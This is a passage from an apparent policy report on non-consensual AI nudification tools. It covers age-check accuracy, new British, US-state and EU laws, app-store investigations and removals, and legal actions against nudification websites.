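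Four social networks start with a different method, using software to infer a user's age from what they do on the site. Ofcom compared the number of users these companies treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used each service. For some services, the company's number was consistently lower. This is partly because Ofcom's estimates include people who weren't logged in, but Ofcom suspects that some services are failing to identify a significant share of their child users.

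Wrongly refused adults are even harder to count. Only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals had succeeded, and many had no appeals process. Some only let refused users repeat the same check. Britain's broadband filters had a similar problem.

People without identity documents depend on having a choice of methods. The services offered three on average, but five offered only one. Because of the challenge age, a 19-year-old who looks 19 will often need a second method, which may well require a document or card they don't have. The fairness of the checks is also uncertain, because several services relied on their suppliers' tests across different groups of people without seeing the underlying data, and only two gave Ofcom accuracy figures broken down by characteristics such as gender, skin tone or age.

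Many other adults could pass but won't try. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey of 5,591 pornography users, 96% of those who still used it but had chosen not to prove their age gave a concern about personal data as a reason. The worry has some basis. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a customer-service supplier may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age. Pornography sites say they mostly receive just a pass or fail from the checking company, but users can't easily confirm this.

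The government plans to bar under-16s from some social networks from spring 2027, so services would have to tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. Griffiths (2026), writing to the government for Ofcom, judged that this should be technically feasible but that fewer methods are available than for checks at 18. Credit cards, for example, can't be used because nobody under 18 can hold one. A challenge age would also be more awkward. With the same three-year margin and invented errors as above, it would be 19, and nearly nine in ten 16-year-olds would need a second check to use a service that the law allows them to use.

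## Laws that ban nudification tools

Even an accurate age check leaves a nudification site open to adults. A ban on the tools applies to users of any age, and in 2026 Britain, Minnesota and the European Union each brought one into force. Lawmakers have to define which tools a ban covers, because software that can make a fake nude of a stranger may also retouch wedding photographs. That definition determines much of the over-blocking and under-blocking before anyone enforces the law.

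Earlier laws mostly dealt with the images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery and gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request. Mai and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover creating or possessing the images. No federal law bans the tools. Several states ban "creating" fake intimate images, but Ding and colleagues note that these laws don't make clear whether the creator is the user, the site's operator or the model's developer.

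### Purpose, design and function

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence from 29 June to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a LoRA as well as a website. Whether a thing is for that use depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances, so a developer can't escape by claiming innocent private motives. Mai and colleagues call this a test of intent, but the enacted wording is more objective. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing without the depicted person's consent.

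The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 is much narrower. It bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery, so a developer with any other real purpose seems to fall outside it. Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess tools designed for making child sexual abuse material, but it does not cover tools designed to undress adults in images.

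The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72, H.F. No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" an image with it, and prohibits anyone from advertising one that does this. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture didn't show. The ban depends on what the service does, regardless of the operator's purpose or the person's consent. The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgement in controlling the result. The exemption presumably protects ordinary photo-editing programs, in which a skilled person can paint a fake nude by hand.

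The EU's amended AI Act bans systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ban applies to providers if such images are the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. A system with adequate safeguards can stay on the market. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

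### Four examples

Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the British or American laws against image generators, so the table gives the most natural reading of each law's text. A court may read the laws differently.

| | Britain (apparent purpose) | Texas (sole intent) | Tennessee (design) | Minnesota (function) | EU (purpose or foreseeable result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing site | Yes | Yes, if it has no other purpose | Only if designed for images of children | Yes | Yes |
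| Face-swap app with no nudity filter | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| General open-weight image model | No | No | No | Depends on the skill the user needs | Unclear |
| LoRA of a named person | If its evident purpose is sexual images | If made only for sexual images | Only if designed for images of children | Probably not by itself | Unclear |

The laws differ most over the face-swap app. Of the 155 such apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, none was marketed as a nudifier, so a sole-intent test would probably miss all 109 that produced the fake nude. Minnesota's test would cover those 109, because uploading two pictures takes no skill. On a literal reading, it would also cover the 16 apps that blocked only some attempts, since the law has no defence for a company that tried and failed to block them all. That would bring the total to 125, or 81%. In Britain, the outcome would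 depend on how the developer marketed the app and what it knew about its customers. If a court decided that the app was for making intimate images, a developer with no filter would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps.

Tests based on purpose don't cover a general open-weight model, because most people use it for other things. Minnesota's exemption is harder to apply to such a model. Setting one up at home takes some skill, but the law refers to skill in controlling the output, and typing a short request into a ready-made program takes very little. The EU rule covers AI "systems", and a downloadable model may not be one until somebody builds it into a program. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the EU extend its ban to the misuse of open-weight models.

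A LoRA of a named person can't produce images until someone combines it with a model. Britain's offence includes "facilitating" the creation of images and adapting a thing for that use, so a person who trains a LoRA at home to make fake nudes of a colleague could commit the offence without sharing the file. Possession alone isn't an offence under this section. A separate offence, for generators of child sexual abuse images, includes possession and carries up to five years in prison, but the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks it as not yet in force.

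The company that hosts such a file has more protection. In Britain a host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it does know. A victim's report could therefore decide whether a host is liable. Minnesota's law leaves Section 230 intact, and a model hub would probably rely on that federal rule, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

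### Why the weights don't reveal a purpose

If police seize a computer that holds an image generator but no prompts, pictures or messages, a court deciding what the generator is for would like an expert to determine that from the generator's file. Mai and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and discuss several possible methods.

Running a model to see whether it can produce fake nudes does not prove that this is its purpose. The test may also create a new abusive image of a victim it was meant to protect.

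Investigators can also try to work out what the developer trained the model on. Membership inference tests estimate whether a particular picture was in the training data. They don't yet have a low enough rate of false positives for a court, although they do better on small files trained closely on a few pictures, as many abusive LoRAs are. The investigator also needs to know which picture to look for. If the image is of an adult, the investigator may have to show that the training combined that person's likeness with nudity, which no existing method can do reliably.

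A third approach checks a LoRA without generating any images. Researchers feed random noise through a model with the LoRA attached, record the activity inside the model and train a classifier to recognise patterns typical of abusive LoRAs. This has worked for LoRAs specialised in child sexual abuse material, but it detects the category of image a LoRA is made to produce, not whether it depicts a particular person.

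Even a perfect method of examining model files could not always show what a file was made for. Two people could train identical LoRAs of the same actress from the same clothed photographs, one to make portraits and the other to make nudes. Courts will therefore have to rely heavily on a file's name, its description, the forum where it circulated and the prompts stored beside it, and careful offenders can avoid leaving most of that evidence.

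Prosecutors could avoid the question if the model itself counted as an illegal image. American guidance on child sexual abuse material covers data that a computer can convert into a picture, such as a zip file. But a zip file unpacks into the exact pictures someone put in it, while a model's weights store patterns from its whole training collection. One experiment that Mai and colleagues cite tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures and got 109 near copies. Most of this research has looked at large models, so LoRAs might reproduce more of their training pictures.

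### Testing without committing a crime

Someone who tests a model's safeguards by asking it for child sexual abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces them. Developers and researchers therefore test with substitutes, and they can't be sure that the results apply to child sexual abuse images. Section 111 of Britain's Act would let the government authorise organisations to test directly. This "technology testing defence" also covers non-consensual intimate imagery. It isn't operating yet, and the United States has nothing comparable.

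The defence would give courts and regulators better evidence about what a system can do. This evidence would be most useful under a test like Minnesota's or the EU's, which depends on the result. It would be less useful for establishing purpose, but it could matter for the British "all reasonable steps" defence. A developer could present results from an authorised tester, and a prosecutor could ask why a developer had never sought any. Police, the security services and Ofcom already have their own defences for handling generators as part of their work.

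Researchers working with adult images can often avoid relying on the new defence. Daffalla and colleagues, for example, tested with AI-generated faces and bodies, so they created no intimate image of a real person.

### Where the bans stand

Minnesota's ban passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, and took effect on 1 August. xAI, the company behind Grok, had sued a few days earlier, and the US Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). In September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it reveals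 little about what the judges think of the free-speech argument (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

The law was in force for two months, during which each unlawful access, download or use could cost an operator up to $500,000. That sum would frighten a company with offices and bank accounts in the United States much more than an anonymous operator abroad.

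The EU's ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries that day. Mantzarlis and Shultz had uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard the pair found was a box for users to tick to confirm they had consent (Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026)).

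A test on the ban's first day can't show what enforcement will achieve. Britain's age checks spread over many months as Ofcom opened investigations, and the European Commission has so far sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta. The sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Even if every site complied, blocking only EU visitors would cut worldwide visits by about a sixth at most. The ban would achieve more if sites closed altogether, as one site under Estonian law appears to have done.

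### Arguments for and against

Campaigners for bans argue that other laws apply too late. Shultz and colleagues say that existing EU rules apply only after the harm and leave victims to find and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. The count of 50 includes old search results for pages that may no longer exist or may never have held an image. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time.

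The search also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a person's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. A law against sharing images can't be applied to such a page, because nobody has made the image yet, but Minnesota's ban on advertising these services probably could be.

Opponents argue that the law should punish people who abuse others and leave software alone. Minnesota's ban is open to constitutional challenge partly because it regulates access to software instead of unlawful conduct, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. xAI has begun suing users who it alleges evaded Grok's safeguards. Suing users is therefore possible, but it requires a separate case against each one, while a single operator may serve millions of users.

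xAI also objects that Minnesota's definition is far too broad. An "intimate part" includes the breast, with no exception for men, so the company argues that a joke picture of a bare-chested president would be illegal (News From The States). The state's lawyers answered in a brief from the Minnesota Attorney General that xAI had challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it, and so must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. That may be enough to win the case, but it wouldn't reassure a company facing $500,000 for each picture. A narrower definition would answer the objection better and would cost victims almost nothing.

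Consent is harder for these laws to handle. Minnesota's law bars a service from making a fake nude even for a woman who uploads her own photograph. The British and EU rules allow for consent, but someone has to verify it, and a ticked box doesn't prove it. To check properly, a service would need to know who is in the picture and whether that person agreed. It would have to collect identity documents along with intimate pictures, so a leak would be far worse than the one at Discord.

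## App-store bans on nudification apps

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores without a court order, so they can act faster than regulators. In January 2026, Google answered questions from the news channel CNBC about a list of nudification apps and removed 31 of them within hours. All 31 had got into the store even though Google's rules already banned such apps.

### How an app gets into a store

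Apple's staff check iPhone apps before customers can download them. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* call for a finished version, a demo account and live servers, so that the reviewer can try every feature. The guidelines ban pornography and hidden features. Google Play's rules explicitly bar apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank.

App-store bans on nudification work best against apps that advertise it. A reviewer who tests a photo editor by changing the colour of a sky may see nothing wrong and approve it. The reviewer would have to ask the editor to undress someone in a photo to learn that it can.

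Each app also needs an age rating, which depends on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire. Parental controls use the rating to decide what a child can download, so they are only as reliable as those answers.

After approving an app, a store can hide it by returning no results for certain search terms, or remove it. Removal stops new downloads but leaves the app on phones that already have it.

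Apple has less control in the European Union and Japan, where developers can distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store. Apple still inspects those apps, but against fewer rules, which in the spring 2026 version of its guidelines didn't include the ban on pornography.

### Three investigations

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, tested the stores three times in 2026. Its staff used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist and tried to undress them or swap their faces onto naked bodies.

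For its January report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) searched for words like "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of apps from a list shared by CNBC. It found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could digitally undress a woman or put her in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, leaving 64 different apps. Apple said it had removed 28 of its 47, though TTP counted 27. Google removed 31 of its 55.

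Some developers changed their apps instead. A Polish company told TTP that its "dress up" app should not have produced a nude, and by 23 January it had released an Android version with stricter checks. It said the iPhone version would take longer.

In April, for *Dangerous by Design*, TTP searched each store for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each term. Of the 46 different apps found on Apple's store, 18 (39%) could produce images of a woman nude or scantily clad. On Google Play, 20 of 49 (41%) could. Most of the search terms referred to nudity or deepfakes, so these percentages don't apply to photo apps in general.

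The stores were also directing customers to these apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for one, and Apple's search suggestions led to nine more apps. After TTP and Bloomberg News shared their findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

In October TTP published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). For the report, it created two accounts on each store for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, one with parental controls and one without. It searched for 14 terms, tested the first 15 results for each and found 135 apps that at least one of the accounts could download. Apple removed 25 apps and Google removed six during the investigation, according to *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

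| | Where the apps came from | Google Play | Apple | Google removed | Apple removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Top results for several terms, plus CNBC's list | 55 | 47 | 31 | 27 or 28 |
| April | First 10 results for 7 terms | 20 | 18 | 7 | 15 |
| October | First 15 results for 14 terms | 135 in the two stores together | | 6 | 25 |

These counts can't show that the January removals worked or that the problem then came back much worse, because TTP changed its method each time. April's search was narrower than January's and didn't use CNBC's list. October's search went deeper and added everyday phrases for editing photos and making videos, which bring up more mainstream apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the October tally includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

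None of the investigations sampled a store at random, so their results can't be used to estimate how many such apps were available. TTP mostly tested free features, so it may also have missed apps that offer nudity only to paying customers.

In April, searches for "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude" brought up several working apps. By October, both stores had blocked those words and "deepfake", and Apple had blocked a fifth term. Google still returned results for ten of TTP's 14 searches, and Apple for nine. Blocking the most explicit words makes the apps harder to find by name, but it doesn't affect apps marketed as ordinary editors.

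### What the download figures count

TTP also gave download figures from AppMagic, an app analytics company. The 64 apps in January had 705 million lifetime downloads, and the 135 in October had 5.5 billion.

Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with nudification. Apps in the January list averaged about 11 million downloads and those in the October list about 41 million, which would make sense if the broader searches had added popular general-purpose editors. People download a video editor mainly to edit videos, and its lifetime total may include downloads from before it had any AI features.

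Sherman (2026), who campaigns for the feminist group UltraViolet Action, wrote in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the two companies had made $3.9 billion from these apps. But that figure is the apps' total revenue from all their features, and the stores keep at most 30% of what customers pay inside an app. Sherman has a stronger objection, which is that the stores profit at all from apps their own rules forbid.

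### Banning a whole category

Face-swap apps are the only category that researchers have tested thoroughly. Daffalla and colleagues at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 of them, and 109 produced a fake nude. According to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026), people had downloaded the unsafe apps almost 60 million times from Google Play. Zeng, one of the researchers, said that the developers of the underlying AI models had not designed them to avoid producing such images, and that neither the app developers nor the stores had taken the necessary precautions.

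If a store banned all 155, the amount of over-blocking would depend on what makes an app abusive.

| An app counts as abusive if it | Abusive apps | Other apps removed | Other apps as a share of the 155 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ever produced a nude | 125 | 30 | 19% |
| produced nudes without blocking any attempt | 109 | 46 | 30% |
| exists mainly to produce nudes (invented: a quarter of the 109) | 27 | 128 | 83% |

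The last row uses an invented number because an app that could produce a nude wasn't necessarily made for that purpose, though some clearly were. beSpacific reports that many developers keep their store descriptions tame but advertise on pornography sites and social media to people who want fake nudes. Nobody has counted how many of the 109 apps do this, so the true figure could be well above or well below a quarter.

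A store could instead require every face-swap app to block nude pictures. That rule would have removed the 109 apps, or all 125 if the store allowed no lapses, and kept the 30 that passed. The other developers could stay by adding a block. Nudity filters would still sometimes refuse innocent pictures, such as holiday photos from the beach.

TTP's retests suggest that developers can add such filters. Three apps on Google Play that had made nudes for the January report refused to do so by April, although all three still put the woman in a bikini. TTP considers bikini pictures a breach of Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. Some developers disagree. One company, whose app makes AI companions from photographs, told TTP that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for another app with bikini templates said that Google had investigated it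 after the January report and found it complied with every policy.

A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini can humiliate her, and it fits this report's definition of nudification. But a shop that lets customers try on swimwear in their own photographs uses the same image-editing feature, and an app can't distinguish the two uses from the picture alone.

Filters also have to cover every way of accessing a model. In TTP's April tests, Grok's own phone apps refused to undress women, but another developer's chat app, which used Grok to make its images, produced a topless picture of the test figure. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this. He tightened the app's moderation and raised its age rating to 18+.

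### Apps that change after approval

A filter rule doesn't help if app reviewers see a different app from the one customers use. In November 2026, WIRED magazine and AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that hid sexual image generators behind services such as pet portraits and fitness. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

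The apps could do this because much of what a modern app displays comes from the developer's server, not from the file the store approved. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that each app contacted a server, which decided whether to show the advertised service or the hidden one. The researchers didn't identify every condition the server used, but how the user had reached the app appeared to matter. Someone who came through the store's front page, as a reviewer might, could see only the pet portraits.

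Apple's spokesperson gave a slightly different account, saying that the apps had complied with the rules at review and that the developers had then replaced the approved website with pornographic content. Both could have happened, but they need different remedies. If developers swap the content after approval, Apple can catch them by checking the app again later. If the server shows reviewers and customers different content, a second check will also fail unless the reviewer looks like a customer.

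AI Forensics found records of 444 apps in the network's website settings, but the apps were never all on sale at once. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that 27 were on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store on 11 September. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, called the apps "disposable" and attributed them all to one operator. If he is right, removing any one of them does the operator little harm.

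The 27 apps on Google Play had more than 350,000 downloads in total. That total is a better guide than TTP's figure of 5.5 billion to the size of the market for apps that deliberately hide a sexual image generator. But it excludes Apple's store and apps that Google had already removed, and it includes downloads by people who only wanted harmless images, such as a picture of their dog as a person.

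Google had removed most of the network's apps before WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 after receiving the details. WIRED reported that similar apps were still appearing as it finished its investigation.

### Age ratings and age checks

Developers can also mislead a store through the age rating. In April TTP found 31 nudification apps rated suitable for minors. Google's spokesperson replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play, but those ratings also rest on what the developer declares. One app in the January report was rated 9+ on Apple's store and 13+ on Google's. Another was open to all ages on Google Play but only to those over 17 on Apple's store.

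商傳媒 describes a face-swap app in the October test that had a 4+ rating and whose advertising showed a woman performing oral sex. TTP's testers bought a subscription using a 13-year-old's account, and the linked parent's account received no notice.

Parental controls made some difference. With the controls on, the Apple account could download 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). Those are at most 75 different apps, so the controls must have blocked at least 60 of the 135. But neither company suggested turning on the controls when TTP set up the accounts. TTP's settings also required a parent to approve each download, and a parent who sees a photo editor rated 13+ has little reason to refuse.

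Members of Congress and state legislators want app stores to take more responsibility for checking users' ages. TTP's test suggests that this would do little by itself to keep children away from nudification apps. All four test accounts were registered to a fictional 13-year-old boy, so the stores already had the information an age check would supply. They offered him the apps because the apps' age ratings were wrong. Age checks would help with children who claim to be adults, but only if the apps have adult ratings.

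From 16 November 2026, Apple will require developers to declare in its age-rating questionnaire whether an app offers dating or a virtual companion for sexual or romantic conversation. Apps that do will be rated at least 18+. Developers still fill in the questionnaire themselves. After TTP's reports, several developers raised their apps' ratings, which should keep some children out but still lets adults use the apps.

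### Letters, warnings and new rules

Most of the removals the stores have announced came after outside pressure. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple removed several within days, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026).

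The threat of removal from an app store probably matters far more to a company with one famous app than to an operator with hundreds of disposable ones. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) reports that Apple warned xAI earlier in the year that it would remove Grok unless the company dealt with sexual deepfakes, and approved an update only after xAI had added safeguards. Regulators in several countries were also investigating Grok at the time, so Apple's warning may not have been decisive.

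Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October, three days after TTP had asked it for comment. It says on the developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers* that apps must proactively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images. Developers who don't add adequate safeguards, or don't fix a problem after a warning, risk removal. Under a separate rule, developers can lose their accounts if they misrepresent an app at review and change it afterwards.

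Sherman calls the change close to empty talk because Apple's rules already forbade these apps. That is true of the ban on hidden features, which Apple describes as long-standing. The duty to prevent abuse goes further, because a face-swap developer can no longer defend the app by saying it was only meant for jokes. Enforcing this duty would require someone to try to make a nude with each app, and Apple's announcement doesn't mention any such test.

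Responding to TTP's October report, Apple said it prohibits nudification apps and removes developers who add such features after review. Google said it doesn't allow apps that let users nudify people, and that it had suspended the offending apps and restricted related searches. In November, US senators warned Apple and other technology companies that Congress would act if they didn't crack down, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

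Even when a store removes an app promptly, people who have already installed it may still be able to use it. TTP found that apps the stores had removed during the October investigation still worked on its test phones, because the developers were still serving existing customers.

### Wrongful removals

Apple says that in a single year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Its review therefore probably stops many apps that outside investigators never see. But Apple doesn't say how many of the blocked apps were nudification apps, and TTP counted only some of the ones that got through, so nobody can work out what share of nudification apps review misses.

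Apple's announcement also doesn't say how many of those apps or accounts were innocent. None of the developers TTP quotes in January and April complains of a wrongful removal, but this is weak evidence that such removals are rare, because TTP had contacted them about problems it had just found in their apps. No researcher has looked for the developers most likely to have a grievance, those whose harmless image editors were removed in a sweep or who deleted a swimwear feature to avoid one.

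To measure over-blocking, someone would have to test by hand a random sample of the apps each store rejected or removed, much as Stark's team did with web pages, but only Apple and Google have the full lists.

Search blocking probably hides some lawful apps too. A person who searches for "deepfake" may want software that detects fake pictures.

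## Action against nudification websites and their suppliers

Nudification websites don't need an app store's approval. In the latest count, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites, which together had about 40 million visitors a month in early 2026. The busiest had 9 million. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers listed only sites they could find through searches and links, and had no traffic estimates for 21 of them.

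In 2023 Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 24 million visitors in one month at 34 nudification services. The trade has probably grown since, but how fast is unclear, because the newer list covers five times as many services and some of the extra visitors may come from better counting.

### Money and suppliers

After the free images run out, credits often cost 10 to 50 cents an image and subscriptions $10 to $20 a month. Some sites also pay affiliates a commission for sending them customers through tracked links. One service claims to have paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million, at up to 40% of the revenue they brought in. If so, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in revenue. Graphika repeats the claim in *Don't Look at This Photograph* but couldn't verify it, and a service that wants more affiliates has a reason to exaggerate.

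The trade's total revenue is much less certain than its traffic. Lakatos and Mantzarlis made what they believe was the first estimate in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, based on a study of 85 sites in July 2025, and put revenue in the millions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue did not estimate revenue.

Operators rent nearly everything else they need. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to host or deliver 62 of the 85 sites, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. The Institute's later survey found that about three-quarters of its 181 sites depended on Cloudflare or Vercel, another web-hosting company. One registrar (a company that rents out website names) had supplied the names of 65 of them.

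A few companies could therefore disrupt much of the trade at once. But the same off-the-shelf services make it easy to rebuild a site elsewhere, so the Institute thinks the companies would have to act together and sustain their efforts.

Finding the operators is harder. They had hidden the registered owner's name on 144 of the 181 sites. One of the busiest sites has a company in England and another in Belize, and Estonian law governs its terms of service. It also uses separate companies to collect the money and provide the service. The Institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership rules.

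### Lawsuits and seizures

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudification sites. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Chiu sued the operators partly because victims can do little themselves. He told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that it is almost impossible to work out which website made an image.

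The first results came in June 2025, when the San Francisco City Attorney announced that ten of the busiest sites were offline or no longer accessible in California (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Some registrars had helped take sites down. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again.

By February 2026, Chiu counted 11 of the original sites as shut down, "at least in California". Two defendants had settled, and he expected to win by default against at least three more. His office was still trying to deliver the court papers to another defendant.

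Neither announcement distinguishes the sites that closed from those that only blocked Californians, which keep most of their customers.

The traffic figures don't show whether the lawsuit reduced use, because each covers a different set of sites. The 16 sites had averaged about 33 million visits a month before the lawsuit. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, from the publication Indicator, reported just over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten of the top sites Indicator tracks, about 70% fewer. The ten busiest sites on the Institute's list averaged 54 million a month between December 2025 and February 2026, about 60% more than the 16 sites, but that list includes face-swap and picture-editing sites that lack safeguards.

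Indicator's comparison over time is better. Visits to its ten sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, a period that began shortly before Chiu announced the ten closures. One site drew 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its earlier average. It may have picked up customers from the closed sites, though nobody has traced where its new visitors came from. A list of leading sites can also hide a real fall in traffic, because it leaves out sites that have closed.

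Prosecutors can go further than a settlement by seizing a website's domain name. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the domain names of 12 sites under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites sold deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people, most of them famous women. A seized domain name stops working in every country, so a VPN does not help users reach it.

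*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one woman's complaint. Prosecutors had not charged anyone, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many more such sites were running. An operator who is still free can repost the same material under a new name unless prosecutors also have the servers.

The Institute thinks some operators run several addresses partly as insurance against losing one. It also found at least 36 automated accounts that make these images on the messaging app Telegram, and some tell users in advance where to go if Telegram removes the account.

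### Leaving one country

Ofcom fined the provider of a nudification site £50,000 in November 2025 for having no age checks, and another £5,000 for not answering a request for information. The site had blocked British internet addresses soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom (2025) took that into account when it set the fine. The company had by then applied to be struck off the British register of companies, according to the BBC's *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. It is also one of the defendants against whom Chiu expects to win by default.

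Ofcom published no traffic figures for the site before or after the block. It has also collected little of the money it is owed in fines. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, about 2% of the total. Most of the 11 are small and foreign, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more often.

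The law also gives Ofcom little power over a site that has withdrawn from Britain, because Ofcom can seek a court order to block a site only while the site is breaking the rules. Once the operator turns British visitors away, the breach ends and Ofcom can't get an order, even though the operator could easily let them back in. Ofcom also can't get an order just because a company hasn't paid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change both rules and clarify that one order can cover copies of a site under new names.

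Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company in September 2025 that people were using its three services to make sexual images of children. Australians were visiting those services about 100,000 times a month, and some of the images were of pupils in Australian schools. The company cut off Australian users that November, as Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reported. The services later came back under a new owner, with age checks.

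Meanwhile, another service's Australian traffic had risen sharply over about six months, to nearly 40,000 visits a month by March 2026. eSafety (2026) doesn't name the service, to avoid advertising it. The timing suggests that some users had switched from the three services that left. Even if the new service had started with no visits, it would have replaced no more than 40% of the visits those three had lost. Users could also have gone to other sites or used a VPN, and eSafety published no total for the whole market.

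The service's provider, in Argentina, ignored eSafety's first approach. eSafety then gave it 14 days to add age checks. By late June, three linked services had withdrawn from Australia, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. The largest, apparently the same service, was by then receiving 50,000 visits a month. eSafety says the seven most used services in the country have now left or taken steps to comply, although the seventh had only promised to at that point.

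| Action | Visits before | What happened | Who could still use the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lawsuit, from 2024 | 33 million a month, worldwide, at 16 sites | 11 closed or blocked California | People elsewhere, where a site only blocked the state |
| Ofcom's fine, 2025 | Not published | Blocked Britain | People elsewhere |
| eSafety's warning, 2025 | 100,000 a month from Australia, at three services | Blocked Australia, then returned under a new owner | Adults in Australia, and people elsewhere |
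| eSafety's order, 2026 | 50,000 a month from Australia, at the largest of three | Blocked Australia until they add age checks | People elsewhere |
| Manhattan seizures, 2026 | Not published | Lost their names everywhere | Nobody, unless the sites return under new names |

Location-based blocks restrict only users in the places where they apply. Even if nobody used a VPN, an Australian block would not protect a woman in Melbourne from a man in Manchester who has her photograph.

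### What an age check misses

The British fine and the second Australian order were both based on rules meant to keep children away from pornography. Age checks verify whether users are adults, but they don't establish whether the person pictured consented, which determines whether an image of an adult is abusive.

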